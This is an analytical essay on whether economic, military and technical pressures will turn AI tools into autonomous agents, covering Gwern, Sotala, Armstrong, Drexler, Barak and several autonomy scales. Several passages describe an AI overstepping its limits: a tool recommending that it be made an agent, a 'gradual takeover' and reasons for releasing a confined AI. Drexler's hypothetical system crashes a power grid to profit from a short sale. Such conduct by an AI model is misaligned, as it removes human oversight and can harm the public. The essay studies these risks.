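The insurance firm's reviewer prevents two out of three errors. Gwern argues that in other cases reviewers have come to cause more errors than they prevent, and that a firm then has no reason to keep them, however much an error costs.

Gwern's clearest case is advanced chess, in which each player is a person assisted by a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the program but still helped a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly lost because they made mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

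This kind of change is unusually easy to detect in chess. Every game ends with a clear result and losing one does little harm, so players could find out when their corrections had begun to make things worse. A hospital would need far longer to learn whether its doctors still improved on a program's diagnoses, and patients would suffer from mistakes made in the meantime.

Gwern similarly claims that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and that it is unclear whether having a pilot oversee the autopilot makes flying safer. This is weaker evidence than the chess results, because accident statistics leave out the flights on which a pilot rescued a failing system. If pilots caused nine of ten accidents but prevented fifty others, removing them would make flying much more dangerous.

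Gwern reports that the US Air Force has found it extremely hard to hire and retain enough drone pilots, and that there are signs operational pressure is reducing their control to a formality. Gwern expects the Pentagon to end up with fully autonomous drones despite its promises to keep a human in the loop. Sotala's chapter adds three military motives for autonomy from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Remote control depends on communication links that an enemy can jam, and it cannot work for a submarine that must stay silent. Air combat is already close to the limits of human reactions. Operating a drone is monotonous, which contributes to accidents, and the operators are expensive.

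Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the US military wants to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene but don't have to approve each action. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is the step from level 5 to level 6 or above. Operators of some missile defence systems already have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy generalise from such cases that autonomous systems will increasingly dominate any broad field where the stakes are high, opponents are trying to win and decisions have to be fast.

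High stakes increase the harm from a wrong action as well as from a late one, so they don't favour autonomy on their own. The time limit matters more. If the missile would land before the operator could decide, the only options are to act without review or not to act. With the error rate from the insurance example, acting without review would be better as long as the harm from a mistake was less than about 67 times the benefit of a success.

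A government can still order its forces, or a private firm, to keep a person in the loop. Regulation, like liability, is an objection to premise 3, because a firm that breaks the rule may lose more in penalties than it gains in speed. In the insurance example, if each error costs the firm $50, an expected fine of just over 18 cents per unreviewed claim would be enough to make it keep its reviewer.

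Getting such rules adopted and enforced everywhere they matter is harder. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that legislation tends to lag behind technology, that interest groups lobby to change it, and that a single country that stays out could gain an economic and military advantage. They were writing mainly about general AI, which is also hard to define in law. They still supported regulation, because many technologies have come under international rules and they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. In the discussion under *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala suggested that regulation might also work for companies that let early forms of general AI run their daily business, but thought the details would be hard to get right.

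As buyers, governments can also add to the pressure. In 2000, the US Congress instructed the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. This created more of the work for which the Air Force was short of people, although it did not require autonomy, since an unmanned aircraft may have a remote pilot.

### Other ways people hand over control

A rule that a person must approve each action doesn't ensure that the person thinks about it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that people who are technically in the loop may lack the time, motivation, knowledge or confidence to check an oracle's advice. They cite a concern about APACHE, a program that advised doctors. As the medical profession came to trust it, doctors might begin to act on its recommendations automatically and find them harder and harder to challenge, until the recommendations in effect determined treatment.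 Officials also have a motive to comply, because nobody can blame them for following the recommended procedure.

The survey gives the example of a robot that locates snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always shoot where it points, their decision is already a formality, so giving the robot its own gun would change little.

This kind of trust also undermines the financial case for review. Suppose the insurance firm's reviewer now glances at each claim for 5 seconds and catches nothing. Each claim takes 10 seconds, including the review, and the error rate is 1.5 per cent, the same as without review. The firm could double its output by approving claims automatically. However expensive errors became, the review would save nothing, because it prevents none of them. The firm might still keep the reviewer to have someone to blame for errors.

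Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, summarises the chapter and lists five reasons why people might deliberately release a confined AI. Profit or competitive pressure is one, and it is the only one that belongs to the demand argument. The others are:

- criminal or terrorist aims;
- ethical or philosophical beliefs, for example that it is wrong to confine a mind;
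- confidence, justified or not, that the system is too weak to do harm or shares human values;
- desperation, as when someone close to death releases a dangerous system because it offers a small chance of survival.

None of these four requires customers or rivals, so some tools could still become agents even if the demand argument failed completely. But a single desperate owner wouldn't produce the steady trend across an economy that the demand argument predicts.

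In a scenario that Sotala calls "the gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to narrow systems, and upgrades eventually make some of those systems general. People know that this is risky, but by then the systems are profitable and much depends on them. In this scenario, the change might also be hard to reverse. For example, if errors become more expensive, an insurance firm that has dismissed its reviewers has to find and train new ones before it can return to the old arrangement.

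### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong considers someone who asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, such as money, energy and influence. The best plan uses those resources most effectively, and they include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. Armstrong concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that the more intelligent the tool, the better this plan would be. The argument does not depend on competitors or impatient customers.

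The recommendation can be less direct. Suppose a health ministry asks a tool how to reduce infections within its current budget. The plan might include connecting the tool to the ordering system so that it can redirect vaccines every morning without waiting for a committee. This would look like an ordinary proposal from the IT department, and it might well save lives. Armstrong also mentions plans that copy the tool's software into an agent, and arrangements in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

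Grace's remedy for manipulative answers was to have a tool score each plan as if someone will carry it out. The tool could still recommend putting the AI in charge, because that plan could score highly if it would work.

One reader objected that a person can tell a tool to do a limited task and stop, and that the tool would disobey if it created an agent to continue the work. Armstrong replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can obey and still suggest a plan that makes it an agent, because stopping a calculation doesn't limit what happens when someone uses the result. The reader answered that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, meaning that a tool gives the plan it was asked for.

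Google Maps searches only through routes, so none of its possible plans involve changing Google Maps. Armstrong's argument applies to a tool that can choose among many kinds of action and understands what it could do itself if someone gave it access. Another reader complained that the scenario was too vague to analyse without a definition of when a tool becomes an agent. Armstrong was confident that the argument worked in a toy example, but thought the real question was how far it generalises to real systems, which would take much longer to answer.

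Even in the toy example, the tool only recommends a plan. Its owner decides whether to accept it, and may prefer a less effective plan that leaves people in charge.

### Limited demand and buyers who want control

That preference contradicts premise 1, because people who want to keep control care about more than the outcome. Most people who play chess, for instance, would gain nothing from a program that played their games for them. The objection also applies to people who want power, since they may have no use for power they can't control. They might buy AI that multiplies what they can do but refuse AI that acts on its own.

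Gwern answers that people differ and some will inevitably choose agents. Whether this matters depends on what the others lose. Novelists can keep approving every change to their manuscripts even if another novelist lets a program make corrections without asking, but a trading firm that keeps its overseers may lose trades to a faster firm that has removed them. People who compete for power presumably want both to stay ahead and to remain in control. If the argument is right, they will give up some control when they can't have both.

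The insurance example shows roughly how strong a preference for control would have to be. If an error costs the firm $50, and its only reviewer and its program work one after the other, the firm would have to charge $3 for a reviewed claim to earn as much per hour as it would from unreviewed claims at $1. Few customers would pay triple. But if the firm can hire more reviewers for $36 an hour, a 50-second review costs 50 cents. Review prevents one error per hundred claims, which saves an average of 50 cents per claim, so customers would not have to pay extra. Buyers who want control can therefore easily afford it in some markets, but can hardly afford it in markets where lost time is the main expense.

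Limited demand has a similar effect. The part of premise 2 about time fails, because a firm gains nothing from working faster when it has no more work to do. Suppose only 50 claims arrive each hour and the insurance firm can process about 65 with a single reviewer. Dropping review would earn it nothing from the extra speed. It would still save the 50 cents in wages if the firm pays the reviewer only for time spent on claims. Dropping review would then pay if an error cost less than $50, compared with about $66 if claims were unlimited and the firm counted the same wages. If the reviewer is on a fixed salary that the firm must pay anyway, dropping review saves no wages, so the firm has a reason to keep it if errors cost anything at all.

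In some markets, the people who use a system don't buy it or decide how it works. Gwern cites YouTube, which used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It switched to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a system toward actions that earn more reward. According to a researcher who led the work, the switch was the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and the new system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of offering familiar content. The recommender became more like an agent because that served the company, and its users had not asked for the change. Its autonomy stayed much the same, since people had not approved individual recommendations before the switch either.

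The size of the incentive across the economy remains unclear. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* was still a one-sentence stub in July 2024. It described AI systems that pursue preferences as likely to be commercially desirable in many cases, but gave no estimate.

Gwern concedes that several things "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, including regulation, unusual circumstances, fear of very bad outcomes and failures that affect many systems at once, such as an attack that takes over a whole fleet of drones. The insurance calculation leaves out simultaneous failures because it uses an average error rate. Without review, the firm processes 720 claims an hour. If a fault made every one of them wrong, at $50 each, the firm would lose $36,000 in an hour, which it might not survive even if it could easily absorb occasional errors.

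The concession makes the economic argument more plausible but less informative. Gwern maintains that there will always be pressure toward agents, but since other forces can stop it, the argument is compatible with both a trading floor without overseers and an airliner with two pilots. Gwern predicts that people will systematically prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse". For the insurance firm, an agent that makes three times as many errors is good enough when an error costs $50 and considerably worse when it costs $100.

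## Whether acting makes a system more intelligent, and whether services could replace agents (2016–2024)

Gwern's economic argument is about the cost of involving people, but Gwern also argues that agents give better answers. A system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments should learn more than one that has to work with whatever people give it. If Gwern is right, even a firm that can easily afford human reviewers would have a reason to buy an agent, and people who restrict an AI to giving advice will get worse advice.

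### Ten tests or 1,023

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest dose of an antibiotic that kills a certain bacterium. The answer is one of 1,024 doses, numbered from weakest to strongest. Each test shows whether one dose kills the bacteria.

If the laboratory waits for each result before choosing the next test, it can start at dose 512. Dead bacteria mean the answer is 512 or lower, and live ones mean it is higher, so half the doses remain either way. Ten tests are enough, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. If the laboratory has to fix all its tests in advance, it needs 1,023, one for every dose except the strongest. If it left out dose 700, it couldn't tell whether the answer was 700 or 701.

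The advantage of choosing examples grows with the precision required. Gwern cites results that Settles collected in 2010 for a toy problem of this kind. To reach an error rate of ε, a system that learns from random examples needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, while one that chooses its examples needs a number that grows with log(1/ε). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many examples if they are random, but only three or four more if the system chooses them.

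These figures count tests, but time may matter more to the laboratory. It could incubate 1,023 dishes on the same night, while ten tests in sequence would take ten nights. The figure of 1,023 also depends on each dish showing only whether one particular dose was enough. If someone knew the answer and would reply to any yes/no question, ten questions fixed in advance would identify the dose, one for each binary digit of its number (counting from 0).

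The laboratory also does not need an agent to reduce the number of tests to ten. A program could display "try dose 512" and leave a technician to run the test, which is how Karnofsky expected a tool to deal with missing data. A technician could easily follow ten such suggestions. Ten million would cause long delays, but then the argument for an agent is again that waiting for people is slow.

### Where a system can make choices

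Gwern lists several levels at which a system can choose, from its internal calculations to the world outside:

- **During a calculation.** An attention mechanism lets a translation program concentrate on the words that matter most for the next word of its output. Other programs decide how long to keep working on a difficult input.
- **During training.** A system can select which examples to learn from next and how large an adjustment to make after each error.
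- **When collecting data.** An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat can ask for more cats.
- **In the design of the system.** A search program can choose the number of layers in a neural network and other settings that engineers used to pick by hand.
- **In an environment.** A system can try something, observe the result and try something better.

Gwern's example of the last level is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that did not appear in those games.

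Human records leave gaps because experts avoid the worst mistakes. A Go program trained only on such records may respond badly to an opponent who mirrors its moves, because nobody in the records played such a poor strategy. Other data may lack successes. A large collection of random robot-arm movements would probably not include any successful grips, so a system could study it indefinitely without learning to pick anything up. A system that can test its best attempt and adjust it has a way to make progress.

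### The superset proof

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and simply display its answer, so it can do everything a tool can. If *T* is the set of ways a tool can behave and *A* the set of ways an agent can behave, then *T* is contained in *A*, and the best option in a larger set is never worse:

best result in *A* ≥ best result in *T*.

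This is correct, but developers get the system that training produces, which may not be the best member of the set. Gwern's two conditions for the proof are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it operates long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses.

An agent can give many wrong answers while it learns which actions help. For example, suppose a tool answers 90 per cent of a clinic's questions correctly, and an equally accurate agent can also consult one of 20 databases before answering. One database would raise its accuracy to 95 per cent, but the other 19 are unreliable and would lower it to 50. The agent tries each database on ten questions. On average, it loses 76 correct answers over the 190 questions it tries with the bad databases and gains half an answer over the ten it tries with the good one. If it then uses only the good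 database, it gains one correct answer in every 20 questions, so it catches up with the tool after about 1,700 questions in all. A clinic with 500 questions would do better with the tool, even if ten tries were always enough to identify the good database.

Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still believe that the best tools and the best agents are equally intelligent.

The proof's meaning of "agent" is also open to question. A translation program that chooses which words to attend to has no aim beyond translating the sentence, and the choice gives it neither more autonomy nor more efficacy. Drexler pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that reinforcement learning need not produce agents. Researchers have used it to train attention mechanisms, to direct a network's access to its memory and to design other networks.

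AlphaGo acted in a great many games, but only on simulated boards. Its developers could have frozen the finished program and had it display moves for a person to play. Most of Gwern's examples therefore support letting a system make choices during development, but they don't show that the finished product has to act. The case for acting is stronger when a system can get the data it needs only by doing the job.

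### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote his report at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He thought people who worried about superintelligence had pictured it too much like a mind. In his alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, a large number of systems each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part, and together they can do whatever a general agent could.

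Drexler observes that people value AI for what it does for them. No single service needs every ability, so nobody has to put every ability into one system. People will keep wanting new services, but building a service is a series of tasks: working out what the client needs, designing a system, testing it and correcting it after use. Engineers were already automating some of these tasks. Once they have automated enough of them, developing new services will itself be an available service, and the services together will be as general as any single agent.

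In this model, a health ministry that wants to cure a disease would have one service search the literature, another propose compounds and another plan the trials, with officials making decisions between stages. If the ministry lacked a service, it would order one.

Drexler concluded that general agents "offer no compelling value". He argued that any technology capable of producing a self-improving general agent could more easily produce services, which developers can test and replace individually and use to check each other's work. He also expected commercial pressure to make services safer. A translation system, for example, may need vast knowledge of the world, but its only task is to translate text. Planning how to acquire resources would slow it down, so developers who optimise for speed and quality would tend to remove such planning.

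He had no objection to agents as products. A self-driving car is a service in his sense, and he expected people to want systems that plan and act. But he saw no need for a single general agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. AI systems could therefore become much more autonomous without contradicting him. He even expected people to hand AI tactical control in markets and armies because it reacts faster. He saw much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice.

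The report also separates acting from learning. Self-driving cars have to drive to gather experience, but they don't have to update themselves as they drive. A car that learned only from its own trips would learn slowly. By pooling the experience of *N* cars, a manufacturer can collect a given amount in 1/*N* of the time, then train an improved version centrally and test it before release.

Drexler conceded that he saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that someone would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people wanted one. He also described how a system trained by reinforcement learning, with internet access and the objective of moving money into certain accounts, might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

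The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are hard to divide between services. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that work. Developers might divide such tasks by letting training determine what each service does and how the services communicate. But people would then no longer know what each service was for, and Drexler's safeguards depend on that knowledge.

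Drexler's report partly answers this. Drexler doubts that training one undifferentiated system on everything would be efficient. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a car that has learned only from driving will have seen few examples. A separate component that has learned about people, including at playgrounds, could supply what the driving data lacks.

Ngo also expected the model to turn into something like an agent from the top down. Someone or something has to combine the services, and a system that does this for any task would need broad knowledge and long-term plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Firms would have reason to put such a system in charge, since a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy adds nothing, and they might give it an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler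 agreed that this was dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others.

Four years after his report, when large language models had arrived, Drexler reviewed it section by section in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had imagined specialised systems, but found that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He acknowledged that this significantly weakened his claim that general agents would be more complicated to build than services, and he accepted that such agents might be more accessible than he had thought. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* also faults the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One reply to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* went further and claimed there was a clear trend toward a single huge system that acts as a unified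 entity.

A single model that does many tasks is not necessarily an agent, though. It can translate a sentence for one customer and summarise a contract for another, and each task ends when the customer has the result. Language models contradicted Drexler about how specialised the underlying systems would be. They were weaker evidence against his claim that bounded tasks can make up most of what people want from AI, and they supported his claim that a system can learn a great deal "without striving and acting".

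### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak built a more general argument on that observation in *GPT as an Intelligence Forklift* (2023), which compares intelligence with physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry 300 kilograms for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but with a forklift he can carry more than she can. He and the forklift have that strength together, although the forklift has no plans of its own.

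Barak's candidate for an intelligence forklift is a pretrained language model. Its developers train it on a fixed body of text to predict how a sequence continues. This skill is broader than it sounds, because people can phrase almost any question as a request for a continuation. His example is to give a model all of the past year's physics papers and ask for the next one. A system good enough at this would be highly intelligent, but it would still only be completing sequences.

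In the comments, Barak replied to Gwern. He accepted that people would build agents and that tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits. He saw tools and agents as suited to different parts of the work. He estimated that developers spent 99.9 per cent of the computation for a model like GPT-3.5 on training the predictor and the rest on turning it into a useful chatbot. A developer who wants to adjust a model trillions of times can't wait for it to act and receive a reward before each adjustment, and training on fixed data avoids that delay.

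He concluded from this that if an agent gets most of its intelligence from a predictor that others can also use, many agents with competing aims are more likely than one that dominates the rest. He added that this outcome might not be any safer.

A commenter replied that a predictor can very easily become an agent, and cited AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to plan and carry out the next step. AutoGPT closely resembles the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. The commenter also expected competitive pressure to make people build such systems. Barak had already said in the post that developers could do this, so they disagreed mostly about how much one can conclude from the share of computation.

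Acting may not make a system much more intelligent. A learner driver spends eighteen years learning to see, judge distances and anticipate other people, and then perhaps forty hours learning to drive. Those forty hours are a tiny share of the learning, but a taxi driver still needs them.

Static data also contains the results of other people's actions. Anyone who reads the notebook of the laboratory that ran ten well-chosen tests can learn the right dose without choosing any tests. Training text includes many such records, which helps explain how a predictor can do so much without acting. But someone still has to run new tests to find the right dose for a new bacterium.

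### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers of such models start with a predictor and then apply reinforcement learning. In the most common version, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems many times. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

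Reasoning models did much better than earlier models, as Gwern would have expected. They can also spend more steps on harder problems, which is one of the choices on Gwern's list. But a reasoning model that only prints an answer is still a tool, and on Barak's view its training may have done little more than bring out abilities the predictor already had.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

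In an invented example, a model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves one in 60 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. With a single attempt, its average success rate rises from 2 to 30 per cent. With 128 attempts, the original model has about a 92 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model is almost certain to solve one and can't solve the other, for an average of 50 per cent. The training has made the model far more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

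Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because the base model gave at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it got right.

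The lost problems also show what can go wrong with Gwern's proof in practice. The network could solve them before it learned by trial and error, so the better behaviour was available, but this training moved the network away from it.

Later work on small models suggests the same thing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that pretraining sets the ceiling on what any later training can achieve. That claim is too strong for its evidence, an experiment in which a little fine-tuning on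 examples was enough to bring out reasoning.

Other experiments have found new abilities. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the ProRL project claimed that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists findings on both sides, including solutions that were absent from the base model.

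Qu (2026) suggests in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning makes it succeed more often. If it has every component skill but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned the functions *f* and *g* separately learned to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)) through reinforcement learning. If the component skills are missing, reinforcement learning can do little, and the model needs other training first.

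A model also has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from its successes. A model that solves a problem once in five attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in a batch of 64, but one that solves it once in 100,000 attempts will succeed in only about one batch in 1,600. In Qu's tests on three small models, some models that could reliably perform every step failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start succeeding, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

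These results support Barak on where the starting ability comes from. They also fit Gwern's description of reinforcement learning as "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Qu's models are in the same position as the robot arm that never grips anything by chance. But the results don't establish a fixed limit on what acting can add. Nearly all of these experiments used small open models and problems with a single final answer, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or interaction with an environment over several turns, might produce new abilities. Barak's figure of 99.9 per cent describes how developers divided their computation in 2023, which they can change.

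Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new ways of reasoning through distillation, which means learning from the outputs of a stronger model. This only partly supports the case for static data, because the stronger model may itself have learned by acting. DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs developers have used in this way, learned by reinforcement learning, so models trained on those outputs benefit indirectly from its trial and error.

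Drexler's predictions were partly right. As he expected, reinforcement learning has worked well on bounded tasks with a clear test of success. But developers have applied it to general models instead of building a separate specialist for each task.

Even if reinforcement learning only made existing abilities more reliable, it would matter a great deal for agents. Solving a problem once in 128 attempts is useful only if someone can check the attempts and discard the failures. A system that books ferries or orders medicines can't easily undo 127 failed attempts. Errors also compound over long tasks. If a system gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task about 0.5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will complete the task about 60 per cent of the time.

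## Ranking language models by performance, generality and autonomy (2023–2026)

The older scales are hard to apply to a language model. SAE's levels cover only driving, whereas people use the same language model to summarise contracts, write programs and keep them company, and it does some of these things much better than others. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore rated AI systems by performance and generality, and put autonomy on a separate scale. They based their levels on SAE's.

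### Performance and generality

Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Above the lowest levels, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. Morris and colleagues classify systems as narrow or general. They expect a general system to learn new skills but do not require it to do physical tasks.

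| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
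| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess engine Stockfish | None |

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, chatbots could write short essays and simple programs at the Competent level, but they were Emerging in mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". The label can mislead, because most people reserve "AGI" for something far more capable. Morris and colleagues thought their second level, Competent AGI, best matched many earlier definitions of AGI.

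These levels are based on what a system could do, whether or not its users achieve that performance. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at the Expert level because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They said it might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work.

### From tool to agent

The autonomy scale describes how people and AI divide the work. For each level, Morris and colleagues gave example risks and estimated how capable a system would probably need to be for people to use it successfully at that level.

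| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Risks introduced | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None beyond the status quo | None needed |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | Using a search engine | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries | Competent Narrow AI |
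| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | Summarising documents | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Training against a chess program | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline in humans' sense of being exceptional | Expert AGI |
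| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that runs itself | Misalignment (pursuing goals its users don't want), concentration of power | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues argue that capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, people might still drive during lessons and licence tests, for pleasure, or when the sensors failed. Similarly, a developer could build AGI but let it work only as a consultant. Morris and colleagues expect designers and users to choose a level of autonomy by balancing safety against other considerations. They don't examine what happens to a designer who chooses a low level while competitors choose a high one, the case that matters for the demand argument.

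A developer can also give a system more autonomy than its capability justifies. AutoGPT was already chaining calls to GPT-4 in 2023, when Morris and colleagues listed full autonomy as "not yet unlocked". They were estimating when people could successfully deploy and adopt such systems, so AutoGPT's existence doesn't contradict them.

The scale also measures something slightly different from how far a system operates without human direction. It seems to measure how large a part AI plays in the joint work, which can grow while a person still takes every action. Morris and colleagues give work on protein folding as an example of level 4, but a program that predicts a protein's shape and displays it takes no action. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, it would be no more autonomous than a route planner that suggests one route. A recommender system that chooses most of a person's entertainment is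 only at level 2, although nobody approves its individual choices. Morris and colleagues intended some of this difference, since they wanted to describe styles of interaction rather than how much control designers give up to computers.

### A chess engine and a chatbot

Stockfish is a Superhuman Narrow AI, the highest performance level. Its autonomy depends on how people use it. It is a tool when a player has it check a finished game for blunders, and a collaborator when a player trains against it. If it plays strangers online unattended, it looks fully autonomous (level 5). But Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 system can act in line with people's wishes and consult them when needed, so an unattended chess engine has no obvious place on the autonomy scale.

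A 2023 chatbot was four performance levels below Stockfish but far more general. Its autonomy level depended on how it was used, and it was a consultant when it summarised documents and a collaborator when someone talked to it for company. It could therefore have the same autonomy level as Stockfish despite the gap in performance, which is a good argument for rating performance and autonomy separately.

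Morris and colleagues' assumption about level 5 also excludes any system that doesn't act in an aligned way, even though they name misalignment as a risk of that level. Their description therefore fits a successful product better than the failures that worry people.

### Four characteristics of agency

A different approach is to list the properties that make a system more of an agent, without arranging them in levels. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four:

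- **Underspecification:** how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if its designers had built it for a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts the distant future.

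They illustrate the idea with a literature review. A researcher using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the text. Given only the topic, a more agentic system would find the papers and compile the review. The researcher would no longer specify which papers mattered, and might not be able to.

Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact and overlaps somewhat with the other three. They regard many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots work in a fixed setting and affect only the product they make.

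The list has no rule for adding up the characteristics. A video recommender trained to keep people subscribed for years scores high on long-term planning and reaches its users directly. A research assistant has more freedom in how it works, but the review it writes has no effect until someone reads it. Neither is clearly more agentic, just as neither the navigation app nor cruise control was clearly more automated.

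The choice of characteristics is also open to dispute. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Chan and colleagues do not include learning. Lassiter and Bent also point out that companies define agents differently. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools, which is closer to underspecification.

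### Why Chan and colleagues expected more agency

Chan and colleagues expected developers to keep building and releasing more agentic systems, partly for economic reasons. Such systems need less human labour, and they may find better solutions because they aren't limited to methods people already know. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake but helped AlphaGo win.

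These two incentives favour different kinds of system. To save labour, a firm has to remove people, but to get something like move 37, it only has to let the program choose its own method. The second incentive can therefore lead firms to make a tool more agentic without giving it permission to act.

Their other reasons included military competition, weak regulation and prestige. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", despite believing that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Companies want impressive research to attract talented staff, and governments want it as a sign of national strength. The European and British regulatory proposals of the time covered particular uses of AI but not the development of agentic systems.

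Agency might also emerge without anyone designing it. Researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt made language models much better at reasoning in sequence, which helps with long tasks. Of the properties on Chan and colleagues' list, this improves planning but does not increase directness of impact, since someone still has to connect the model to something it can act on.

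As evidence that the trend had begun, they cited Google's use of reinforcement learning to control data-centre cooling, Amazon's use of it in supply chains, and recommenders at Meta, YouTube and Spotify. These cases show that large companies were willing to deploy such systems, but not how common the systems were or how much human approval they replaced.

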